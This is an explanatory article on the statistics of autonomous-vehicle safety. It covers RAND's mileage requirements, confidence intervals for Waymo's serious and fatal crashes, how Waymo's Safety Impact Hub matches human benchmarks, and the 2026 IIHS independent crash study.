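After *n* miles with no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/*n*. For a million miles, that bound is about three events per million miles, so we can't rule out a rate of two.

To show that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet must, by the same rule, drive 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. This is the best-known figure in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

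The figure of 275 million miles depends on which year's death rate is used and on the level of confidence required. In later testimony, RAND used the 2015 rate of 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 267 million miles. Kalra and Paddock noted that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components. At that level, 64 million miles would be enough, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass half the time.

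### Why RAND's other figures run to billions

A real fleet will have some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it must drive to measure its death rate. The margin of error on a count of *x* events is roughly 1.96/√*x* as a share of the count. A 20% margin requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Showing a small improvement is even harder. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have to drive 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or about 55 years of driving at Waymo's 2026 pace. For a 5% improvement, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles.

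| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than this, after no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than this, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

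Kalra and Paddock called even these figures optimistic, because they were calculated as if the human rate were known and fixed. The human death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and minor crashes are never reported to the police.

*Driving to Safety* concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. That still holds for deaths, but Waymo's 271 million driverless miles to June 2026 exceed every figure in the columns for injuries and crashes. Waymo drove most of those miles while carrying paying passengers, so the evidence came after the decision to deploy. The number of miles needed also falls quickly as the improvement over human drivers grows, and the improvements Waymo reports are much larger than 20%.

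### What three serious crashes can prove

Waymo compares itself with human drivers on crashes that seriously injured or killed anyone, inside or outside its cars. Over the 220.6 million miles it had driven by March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer such crashes, or 47 fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That works out to about 3 crashes, compared with about 50 expected from human drivers.

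A count as low as three depends heavily on luck. The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events occur independently and at a steady rate. If a fleet averages μ serious crashes over some distance, the chance of exactly *k* is e^(−μ)μᵏ/*k*!. The 95% interval for μ contains every average that fits reasonably well with a count of three. It runs from 0.62, at which three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time, to 8.77, at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

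Dividing both ends of the interval by the 50 expected crashes gives 1% to 17% of the human number, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. The interval is wide, with a top 14 times its bottom, but all of it is far below the human rate.

Waymo has since extended the data to June 2026, by which time the fleet had driven 271.3 million miles. The count was still about 3, now against 58 expected. The best estimate of the reduction rises to 95%, and the range narrows slightly, to between 85% and 99%.

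A percentage can be misleading without its interval, as the results for single cities show. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of having none. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, and such a fleet would have a 15% chance of having none.

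The count of three may also rise. Waymo counts a crash only if a police report classifies someone's injuries as incapacitating or fatal, and it marks the crash "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account of a June 2026 collision in Scottsdale, Arizona, in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo car stopped at a red light. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

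Three more crashes with reported serious injuries happened after the June cut-off. In July, a car that had just struck a pedestrian in Los Angeles crossed the centre line and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. Waymo's reports on the same site describe the other two crashes. In one, an SUV sped across a junction into oncoming traffic in Los Angeles in September. In the other, a speeding car in Atlanta in October struck an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped for it.

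If police class all four as serious and there are no others, the count would be 7 by the end of October, against roughly 73 expected. The reduction would be about 90% (range 80% to 96%). The 95% could easily fall by several points, but it would take many more such crashes to bring the rate up to that of human drivers.

### The two fatal crashes

Press accounts and federal records describe two fatal crashes that involved a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat. In the first, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the other vehicles and a dog. Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that, according to federal records, this was the first fatal collision in the United States involving a car without a driver.

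The second was in Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025. The Waymo, also empty, was travelling at 8 miles per hour. It had slowed to turn right into a car park and was giving way to a pedestrian, according to Waymo's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of the Waymo. Less than a second later another vehicle hit the motorcyclist and drove off, according to a Waymo spokesperson cited by Boing Boing (2025). Most of this comes from Waymo, but the police search for a hit-and-run driver is consistent with this account.

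Waymo's count of three serious crashes probably includes both deaths, since its figures for each city imply two such crashes in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area.

Waymo was driving 4 million miles a week when it passed 275 million driverless miles in July 2026. It has not met RAND's zero-event test, which requires 275 million miles without a death, because its first death came after about 50 million miles. The required distance rises with each death. To show that its rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet needs 435 million miles if it has had one death and 578 million if it has had two.

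Waymo also cannot restart the count after the Tempe crash. If the count could restart after each death, even a fleet no safer than human drivers would eventually record 275 million miles without one. A new starting point is fair only if someone chooses it for a reason other than a death, ideally in advance.

The human rate includes every death, whoever was at fault, so leaving out both Waymo deaths because the cars did little or nothing to cause them would make the comparison inconsistent. Leaving out blameless vehicles on both sides would lower the human rate and increase the distance Waymo has to drive. Fault is also sometimes unclear. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* describes a Waymo in Phoenix that braked for a cat, hit it anyway, and set off a chain of rear-end collisions. The writer could not tell whether the car should have seen the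 cat sooner.

Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, about a third below the human rate of 2013. The 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7, so the true rate could be anywhere from less than a tenth of the human rate to more than double it. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two deaths or fewer over that distance 43% of the time. But the count rules out a fleet several times as deadly as people, which Google's 1.3 million test miles were too few to do.

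Even this comparison is rough, because 1.09 is a national rate that includes motorways and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. Waymo has published a benchmark for how often human drivers in its cities are involved in fatal crashes, but does not yet report its own result against that benchmark because it considers its mileage too low.

If there is no third death, Waymo will reach 578 million miles around the end of 2027, or sooner if the fleet grows. But avoiding a third death until then is far from certain, even if its cars are very safe. A fleet with a death rate 80% below the human rate would have only about an even chance of driving the remaining 307 million miles without another death.

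### Old miles and new software

All these calculations assume that the fleet stays the same throughout. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini's point that RAND's argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo's fleet does not meet that condition. In May 2026, Waymo issued a recall because its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), all the affected cars had already received an interim fix, so slightly different driving systems drove the miles before and after it.

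Waymo answers that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that dividing the record by software version would leave too little data in each part. The first point is correct. According to Waymo, its fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so 37% of the miles it had driven through June 2026 came in the final six months of that period.

The second point is less of an obstacle than it sounds, at least for serious injuries. Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes for the period to December 2025, which implies that all three had happened by then. It therefore had none in the first half of 2026, when human drivers would have had about 20. By the zero-event rule, that is a reduction of at least 85%, nearly as strong a result as the whole record gives. If the Scottsdale crash counts, the minimum falls to 76%. These figures are approximate because they come from subtracting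 one update from another, and Waymo revises the human benchmark each time.

It is harder to show that a single software release is safe. If Waymo replaced its software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles, over which human drivers would have between three and four serious crashes. A version would barely pass the zero-event test if it had no serious crashes, and would fail if it had one. A month of driving would provide almost no evidence about deaths. A company therefore needs other evidence to judge whether next month's version is safe.

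Shared software also weakens the assumption that crashes are independent. One person's bad driving doesn't make other people drive badly, but a faulty update reaches thousands of cars at once and could cause a cluster of crashes in a week. A Poisson interval reflects chance variation in the number of crashes over the miles already driven, but does not allow for a faulty update in the future.

### A tiny share of American driving

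Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, more than 10,000 times Waymo's total to June 2026. Waymo's record can still be compared with theirs, for the same reason that an opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

The squared margin of error on the ratio of two crash rates is roughly proportional to 1/*x* + 1/*y*, where *x* is the number of crashes in the driverless fleet and *y* the number among human drivers. In an example Waymo gives from an earlier stage, its cars had been in 34 crashes that set off an airbag over 71.1 million miles, while the human benchmark had about 29,000 over 17.8 billion miles. 1/*x* is 0.029 and 1/*y* is 0.00003, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 34 crashes. Using all the driving in the country as the benchmark would increase *y* but barely change the margin of error. Waymo found that the confidence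 interval barely changes once the human benchmark exceeds 100 million miles, and that its 71% reduction would have been statistically significant against a benchmark of as few as 10 million.

The number of crashes in the smaller fleet therefore limits precision, which is why Waymo has a firm result for airbag deployments but not for deaths. A small fleet can also be unrepresentative, and driving more miles on the same streets does not fix that. The five cities in Waymo's data get almost no snow, so another billion miles there would not show how its cars handle a Minneapolis winter.

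## Waymo's own comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes its crash record on a web page called the Safety Impact Hub, the source of most of the counts in the previous section. The comparison requires the number of crashes and miles driven for both Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo's figures are fairly easy to count, but building a human benchmark for the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of street takes several steps, some of which change the result considerably.

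### Matching the crashes

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it files under the Standing General Order, a federal order in force since 2021 that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covers even trivial contact. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles and objects changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. People seldom call the police over such minor collisions, so comparing all of Waymo's reported crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

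The Hub therefore uses outcomes that both sets of records capture reasonably well.

| Outcome | What counts for Waymo | What counts for human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | Its report to NHTSA mentions an injury to anyone | Police recorded an injury; Waymo then raises the total to allow for unreported crashes |
| Airbag deployment | An airbag opened in any vehicle | Police recorded an open airbag in any vehicle |
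| Serious injury or worse | Police classed someone's injury as incapacitating or fatal | The same |

All three outcomes include people outside the Waymo, and none takes account of fault. Waymo excludes crashes in which its car was legally parked or untouched, because police records do not list such cars among the vehicles in a crash. This makes the Waymo and human data consistent, but it also excludes any crash that a Waymo causes without being touched.

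To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo combines state crash records with state estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its own mileage is still small. Local data matter because human crash rates vary widely by location. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that drivers on Memphis's surface streets (all roads except freeways) are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston.

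The rate also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a taxi fleet's record includes every one of its cars that crashes, whoever else was involved. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using 1.9 instead of 3.3 as the benchmark would make an average fleet look nearly 80% worse than average.

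NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. The true number would then be 1.47 times the police count (1 ÷ 0.68), so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers by that factor. It does not adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, although police probably miss a few of those crashes too.

### Matching the streets

Even within a county, some streets are much more dangerous than others, and Waymo's cars spend more of their time in busy commercial districts than the average driver does. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what the human crash rate would be if people drove where Waymo drives. It divides each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculates the human crash rate in each. The benchmark is the average of these rates, with each cell weighted by its share of Waymo's miles.

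Take an invented county with two cells:

| | Human miles | Human crashes | Rate per million miles | Share of Waymo's miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 2 million | 16 | 8 | 60% |
| Suburb | 8 million | 24 | 3 | 40% |
| County | 10 million | 40 | 4 | 100% |

The county's ordinary rate is 4 crashes per million miles. Weighting it by Waymo's miles raises it to 6 (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3). If Waymo had 2 crashes per million miles, its rate would be 50% below the ordinary rate and 67% below the weighted one, with no change in how its cars drove.

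The actual adjustments were smaller but still substantial. Weighting by Waymo's miles raised the human injury rate by 38% in San Francisco, 34% in Los Angeles and 19% in Phoenix. The serious-injury rate rose by 47% in San Francisco and barely changed in Los Angeles.

Weighting can also make the comparison less favourable to Waymo. It lowered the human rate when Waymo's driverless cars drove mainly in the Sunset, a quieter district of San Francisco, and began to favour Waymo only as the service spread to the crowded north-east of the city.

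A rough calculation shows how much these corrections affect the Hub's results. In San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles combined, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. Without the corrections for streets and unreported crashes, and using the 2024 street weights, the reduction would be about 64%. The reduction in airbag deployments would fall only from 80% to 75%. Both corrections are sensible, but the 32% figure for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. The airbag figure is therefore more dependable than the injury figure.

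### Results by type of crash

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed peer-reviewed version of the comparison. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025 and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes of this type than human drivers (95% interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer in which an airbag opened (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also less common by a statistically significant margin, and no type was significantly more common.

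The Hub now covers nearly five times that distance, 271.3 million miles to June 2026. Besides the 95% reduction in serious crashes, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than the benchmark and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. It had about 182 injury crashes, compared with an estimated 1,023 or so for human drivers. Allowing only for chance, the reduction in injury crashes ranges from roughly 79% to 85%, but this range does not include uncertainty in the 32% correction.

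San Francisco strongly affects the total. It accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the expected injury crashes, because human drivers have a high injury crash rate there. In the other four cities combined, the reduction is 73%.

The gains are also uneven across types of crash.

| Type of injury crash, to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
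| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Sideswipes and similar | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. Waymo's reduction in rear-end injury crashes was also 48% in the Hub's March 2026 data, so the weaker result is not limited to one quarter. Excluding rear-end collisions, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 89%.

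A careful driver can avoid running a red light or hitting a tree, but has less control over the driver behind. That probably explains much of the pattern, though the Hub's totals do not separate cars that hit a Waymo from cars that a Waymo hit. Waymo's own driving may also contribute. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed Waymo's most serious recent crashes and found that nearly all of Waymo's possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. A car that stops where other drivers don't expect it to is more likely to be hit from behind, even if the other driver is legally at fault.

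Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that opened an airbag, against 13 expected, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. These crashes matter more than their number suggests because head-on collisions make up a larger share of fatal crashes than of minor ones, so the 82% reduction in all injury crashes may not carry over to deaths. An oncoming car that crosses the centre line gives any driver little time to react, so Waymo may have less room to improve on human drivers here.

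*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared the mix of crashes in driverless fleets with the mix among human drivers, without using mileage. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than crashes overall, its share shrinks. The study found results in the same direction as Waymo's for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. In the Hub's figures, intersection collisions make up 39% of expected injury crashes but 8% of Waymo's.

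### Freeways

None of these results applies to freeways. Freeways have no intersections and few pedestrians, so people crash less often per mile on them. Adding freeway miles to the Hub without changing the benchmark would therefore bias the comparison in Waymo's favor.

Waymo's researchers have built a separate benchmark for freeways. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) found that human drivers' injury crash rate on freeways ranged from 0.7 per million miles in Phoenix to 2.4 in Atlanta. Neither the paper nor, so far, the Hub includes a freeway result for Waymo. A first result for injuries could come soon, because by the zero-event rule, about 4.3 million freeway miles in Phoenix without an injury crash would be enough to show a rate below the human one. A result for serious injuries, the larger worry at freeway speeds, would take much longer.

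### Empty cars

Waymo's taxis drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, for example on the way to a customer. Critics suspect that this explains part of the company's low injury rate, since an empty car has nobody inside to be hurt.

They are probably right about a small part, but the data against the rest of their objection is convincing. An airbag opens whether or not anyone is sitting behind it, and the reduction in airbag crashes is the same 82%. Single-vehicle crashes are an even better test, because the people at risk are mostly those in the car. Human drivers would have had 54 such crashes that opened an airbag, and Waymo had none. An empty back seat doesn't protect pedestrians, yet Waymo injured them in 93% fewer crashes.

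Even if half of Waymo's miles were empty and all its injury crashes happened in the other half, its rate with passengers aboard would be 1.34 injury crashes per million miles, double the published 0.67 but still 64% below the benchmark of 3.77.

Another complaint about empty miles is that they expose other people to risk without taking anyone anywhere. By the same calculation, if a Waymo drives two miles for every mile with a passenger, it has 1.34 injury crashes, including those on empty miles, for every million miles with a passenger. The Hub's percentages leave out this substantial added risk.

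### Drunk drivers and old cars

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and some of them drive cars without modern safety equipment. A computer can't drive drunk, so beating that average may seem a modest achievement.

Waymo replies that the average human driver is the right comparison for judging how its cars affect road safety today. This is an argument about which question to answer first, so data can't support or refute it. A rider choosing between a Waymo and a sober friend with a new car needs to know how Waymo compares with sober drivers in new cars.

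Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Noah Goodall that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. Lowering the Hub's injury benchmark by a third would reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to 73%. The advantage would disappear only if good drivers crashed 82% less often than average. Goodall's estimate covers all crashes that police would be expected to record, and it may not hold for serious ones, in which alcohol and speed play a larger part. Waymo has also built a model of an attentive driver for simulations, but cannot turn it into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively.

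A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo's advantage over human drivers in insurance claims barely shrank when the human-driven cars were limited to recent models.

Professional drivers would be another useful standard. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared early driverless fleets in San Francisco with Uber drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the Uber drivers, and Cruise's crashed considerably more often. The evidence in Waymo's favor is weak because Waymo had driven only about a million miles and ride-hailing companies do not report minor crashes in a standard way. Still, Cruise's result is a reminder that removing alcohol and fatigue does not by itself make a car safe.

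Fitzgerald (2026), in *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, prefers a comparison with public transport, citing the transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of public transport passengers. A Waymo trip that replaces a car trip probably makes the streets safer, but one that replaces a bus trip may not. The Hub's data can't be used to separate the two cases, because they include crashes per mile but not how riders would otherwise have travelled.

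### Night and bad weather

The Hub compares Waymo with human drivers on the same streets but doesn't adjust for the time of day. Taxis work late, when the risk is much higher, so this should make Waymo look worse than it is. In San Francisco, Chen and colleagues found that 40% of Waymo's miles fell between 6.30 pm and 3 am, compared with 24% for all traffic. When they adjusted for the time of day alone, the human injury rate rose by 5% and the airbag rate by 16%. They had to use traffic data from 2016 and could not adjust for street and hour together.

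A newer paper does both. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, used detailed traffic counts from the data company Inrix to build a benchmark for four counties, and compared it with 127 million Waymo miles to September 2025. Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 4 am, at two to six times the average. Against drivers on the same streets at the same hours, Waymo had these reductions:

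- any injury: 82% (95% interval 77% to 88%)
- airbag deployment: 86% (80% to 93%)
- serious injury or worse: 90% (78% to 100%)

The injury and airbag rates were significantly lower in every period of the week. For serious injuries, the difference was significant only late at night, when human drivers have enough such crashes for a comparison.

These data address the objection about time of day but strengthen the one about drunk drivers. Waymo says that 189 of the 359 injury crashes its cars avoided would have happened between 8 pm and 4 am. Impaired driving is most common at those hours, so a benchmark matched by hour includes more drunk drivers than an ordinary one. A sober person driving home at 2 am would also be clearly safer than that benchmark. Much of the benefit therefore comes from replacing drivers when they are most likely to be impaired, though the reduction in crashes is still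 real because those are the drivers a taxi replaces at that hour.

The comparison still does not account for weather. As of 2024, Waymo's cars did not operate when fog, rain or blowing sand passed certain limits, but the human benchmark included crashes in those conditions. Chen and colleagues argue that such weather is uncommon in these cities. The bias is probably small there, but it could be large in a city with long winters.

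### A company marking its own work

Waymo employees designed the method, wrote the papers above that set out and apply the benchmarks, and run the Hub. Waymo's Scanlon and Kusano, with colleagues, warn in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that as data accumulates, it becomes easier to try many analyses and publish only the flattering ones. They recommend that companies publish their benchmarks before they have many miles to compare, fix the reporting period in advance and give outside researchers access to the data.

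Waymo's record of following this advice is mixed. It published the freeway benchmark before any company was selling freeway rides in driverless cars, so it could not have adjusted that benchmark to suit its results. But Chen and colleagues introduced the street weighting in 2024, when Waymo already had 22 million driverless miles and could see that the change would help. The reason for the weighting is sound, but the timing makes it harder to rule out that Waymo chose it because it helped.

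The strongest part of Waymo's reply is that it lets anyone download a list of the crashes in each category, its mileage in every map cell and the human figures for the same cells. A sceptic can remove the weighting, change the 32% or leave out San Francisco, and see how the results change. *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the study by Kusano and colleagues after peer review, but that is a weaker safeguard because reviewers normally judge the analysis they receive, not the ones the authors discarded.

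Outsiders still have to trust Waymo on mileage. The Standing General Order does not require companies to report it, and IIHS points out that Waymo provides its driverless miles voluntarily. If Waymo overstated its miles by 10%, its true injury rate would be 10% higher than the Hub's and the reduction would be 80% instead of 82%. The reduction would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its miles more than fivefold, which is hard to believe of a company that also reports its trips to California's regulators.

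### More crashes at a lower rate in Los Angeles

As Waymo grows, its crash count will rise even if its cars keep getting safer. In Los Angeles, Waymo had driven 51.8 million miles by March 2026, with 0.91 injury crashes per million miles, or about 47 crashes. By June it had driven 67.1 million miles and the rate had fallen to 0.86, or about 58 crashes. The number of crashes rose by 23% because miles grew by 29% while the rate fell by only about 5%.

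Waymo had eleven new crashes in those three months, while human drivers would have had about 38 over the same additional distance. Without that comparison, the increase would look alarming, because Waymo's total for all its previous time in the city was 47.

Waymo's lower crash rate in Los Angeles does not seem to come from moving to easier streets, because the weighted human benchmark there rose slightly between the two updates, from 2.42 to 2.49 injury crashes per million miles. The figures also do not establish that the cars improved. The new miles produced eleven crashes, or about 0.72 per million, but a fleet still crashing at the old rate of 0.91 would have had eleven or fewer about one time in four.

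## Independent crash and insurance studies

Waymo's comparison persuaded few of the academics Zipper (2026) interviewed that January for *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, said, "I haven't seen any unbiased, transparent analysis on autonomous vehicle safety". Six months later IIHS, which insurers fund, released the closest thing to such an analysis so far. In *Rise of the machines*, its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared driverless crashes with state police records from the same urban areas. They chose their own method but still relied on Waymo's crash descriptions and mileage.

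### Which crashes would a person have reported?

People report only about half of their crashes to the police, so Waymo raises its count of human drivers' crashes to compensate. The IIHS researchers instead removed the driverless crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

The study began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates. For example, General Motors and Cruise both filed reports on each Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The study excluded 239 of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or there had been no real crash, such as when a car ran over small debris. It excluded two more because they lacked a usable description.

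For each of the remaining 736 crashes, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. A crash that opened an airbag always counted as reportable, but one in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene probably did not. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the rest by discussion.

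They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups, which together made up 22% of the total. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95% interval 60% to 75%). Both rates exclude freeways.

The result depends heavily on the judgement of the researchers, who set aside 308 of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample. Counting only the 25 clear cases would raise the reduction to 88%. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly set aside 139 of the 308, nearly half.

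In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Doyeon Jang, who lists no company affiliation, checked this step by using a language model to apply a written version of the same test. The model classified 26.8% of crashes as reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's count of reportable crashes rose in proportion, its reduction would be 61%.

Teoh and colleagues call their count conservative, partly because federal records show police involvement in only 68% of the "yes" crashes and 42% of the "maybes". But the records also show police involvement in 16% of the much larger group of crashes they rejected. Together, these shares imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. Applying the same shares to Waymo's driverless cars gives about 83 crashes and a reduction of 59%. The researchers' count may therefore be slightly low, but Waymo has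 far fewer crashes than human drivers whichever count is used.

### Results by city and type of crash

| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% more |
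| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The Austin result is almost uninformative, because two crashes are consistent with anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate. The overall figure changes little after adjusting for the fact that human drivers did most of their miles in different cities and years from Waymo. Weighting each city and year by Waymo's own mileage gives 206 expected crashes and a reduction of 69%.

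The results by type resemble Waymo's own.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Difference from human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car runs into the back of another | 2 | 91% fewer | 63% to 98% fewer |
| Another vehicle runs into the back of the car | 13 | 40% fewer | 65% fewer to 3% more |
| Side-on and angled collisions | 23 | 61% fewer | 41% to 74% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 85% fewer | 60% to 94% fewer |
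| Cyclist | 3 | 19% more | 62% fewer to 3.7 times as many |
| Any injury | 14 | 81% fewer | 68% to 89% fewer |

The cyclist figure looks bad but is based on three crashes. The rear-end figures deserve more attention. They show that Waymo's cars seldom hit the vehicle in front, and that other drivers may hit Waymos from behind no less often than normal.

The researchers worked out who hit whom from company descriptions, which can be misleading. In 26 crashes in Jang's data, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The language model classified only seven of them that way from the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for rear-end crashes. Driverless cars from all companies struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them, while human drivers struck and were struck equally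 often. IIHS found a similar ratio for Waymo, 2 to 13.

A larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, 41% compared with 27% for human drivers. Nobody publishes mileage by lighting conditions, so these figures cannot establish that Waymo drives worse at night. The difference is about what would be expected from its late operating hours.

Empty cars explain some of the reduction in injury crashes. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 had nobody inside, and six of those crashes caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people aboard. If the share for occupied cars had applied to all 64, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 81%. Jang found a larger effect across all companies, with empty cars accounting for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone was hurt.

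Waymo's spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the study "confirms our previous peer-reviewed analyses". The study supports those analyses on injuries, but it does not test Waymo's boldest claim, that its cars are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quoted that claim alongside the findings. The claim is based on serious injuries, but only two of the 64 crashes caused one, and IIHS calculated no separate rate for them. The IIHS results amount to about three times fewer crashes and five times fewer injury crashes.

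Teoh and colleagues caution that beating the human average does not by itself make a fleet safe, and they warn against applying the result to new cities or other companies. They also could not exactly match the roads that Waymo and human drivers used. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Liu also told Zipper that comparing slow city streets with ordinary driving was "not apples to apples". Slower streets should make Waymo's crashes milder, but not necessarily rarer, since many of those streets are busy.

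Reading every description also took so long that the researchers consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately, and to grade injuries on the scale police use. Waymo told Axios it supports more robust reporting.

### Why the San Francisco results differ so much

IIHS found 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, while the figures on Waymo's Hub imply about 90% fewer injury crashes there. Both results can be correct because they cover different crashes and use different drivers for comparison.

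The IIHS figure is uncertain. Most of Waymo's miles in the area came in 2024, when the official estimate of human driving there jumped by 29% and the human crash rate fell as a result. Weighting each year by Waymo's miles lowers the estimated reduction to 27%, which could be due to chance. But Teoh and colleagues suspect that the jump may be a data error, and using the human rate for 2023 instead would raise the estimated reduction to 43%.

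Changing the outcome measured makes a bigger difference. In the IIHS data, Waymo had 0.31 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers had 1.27, a reduction of about 75%, although Waymo's rate is based on only five crashes. Including property-damage crashes narrows the gap because police in the region seem to record few of them. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human total there, compared with 41% in Austin, where the damage threshold for reporting is also $1,000. At Austin's ratio, the human rate for all crashes would be about 3.1 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 50%.

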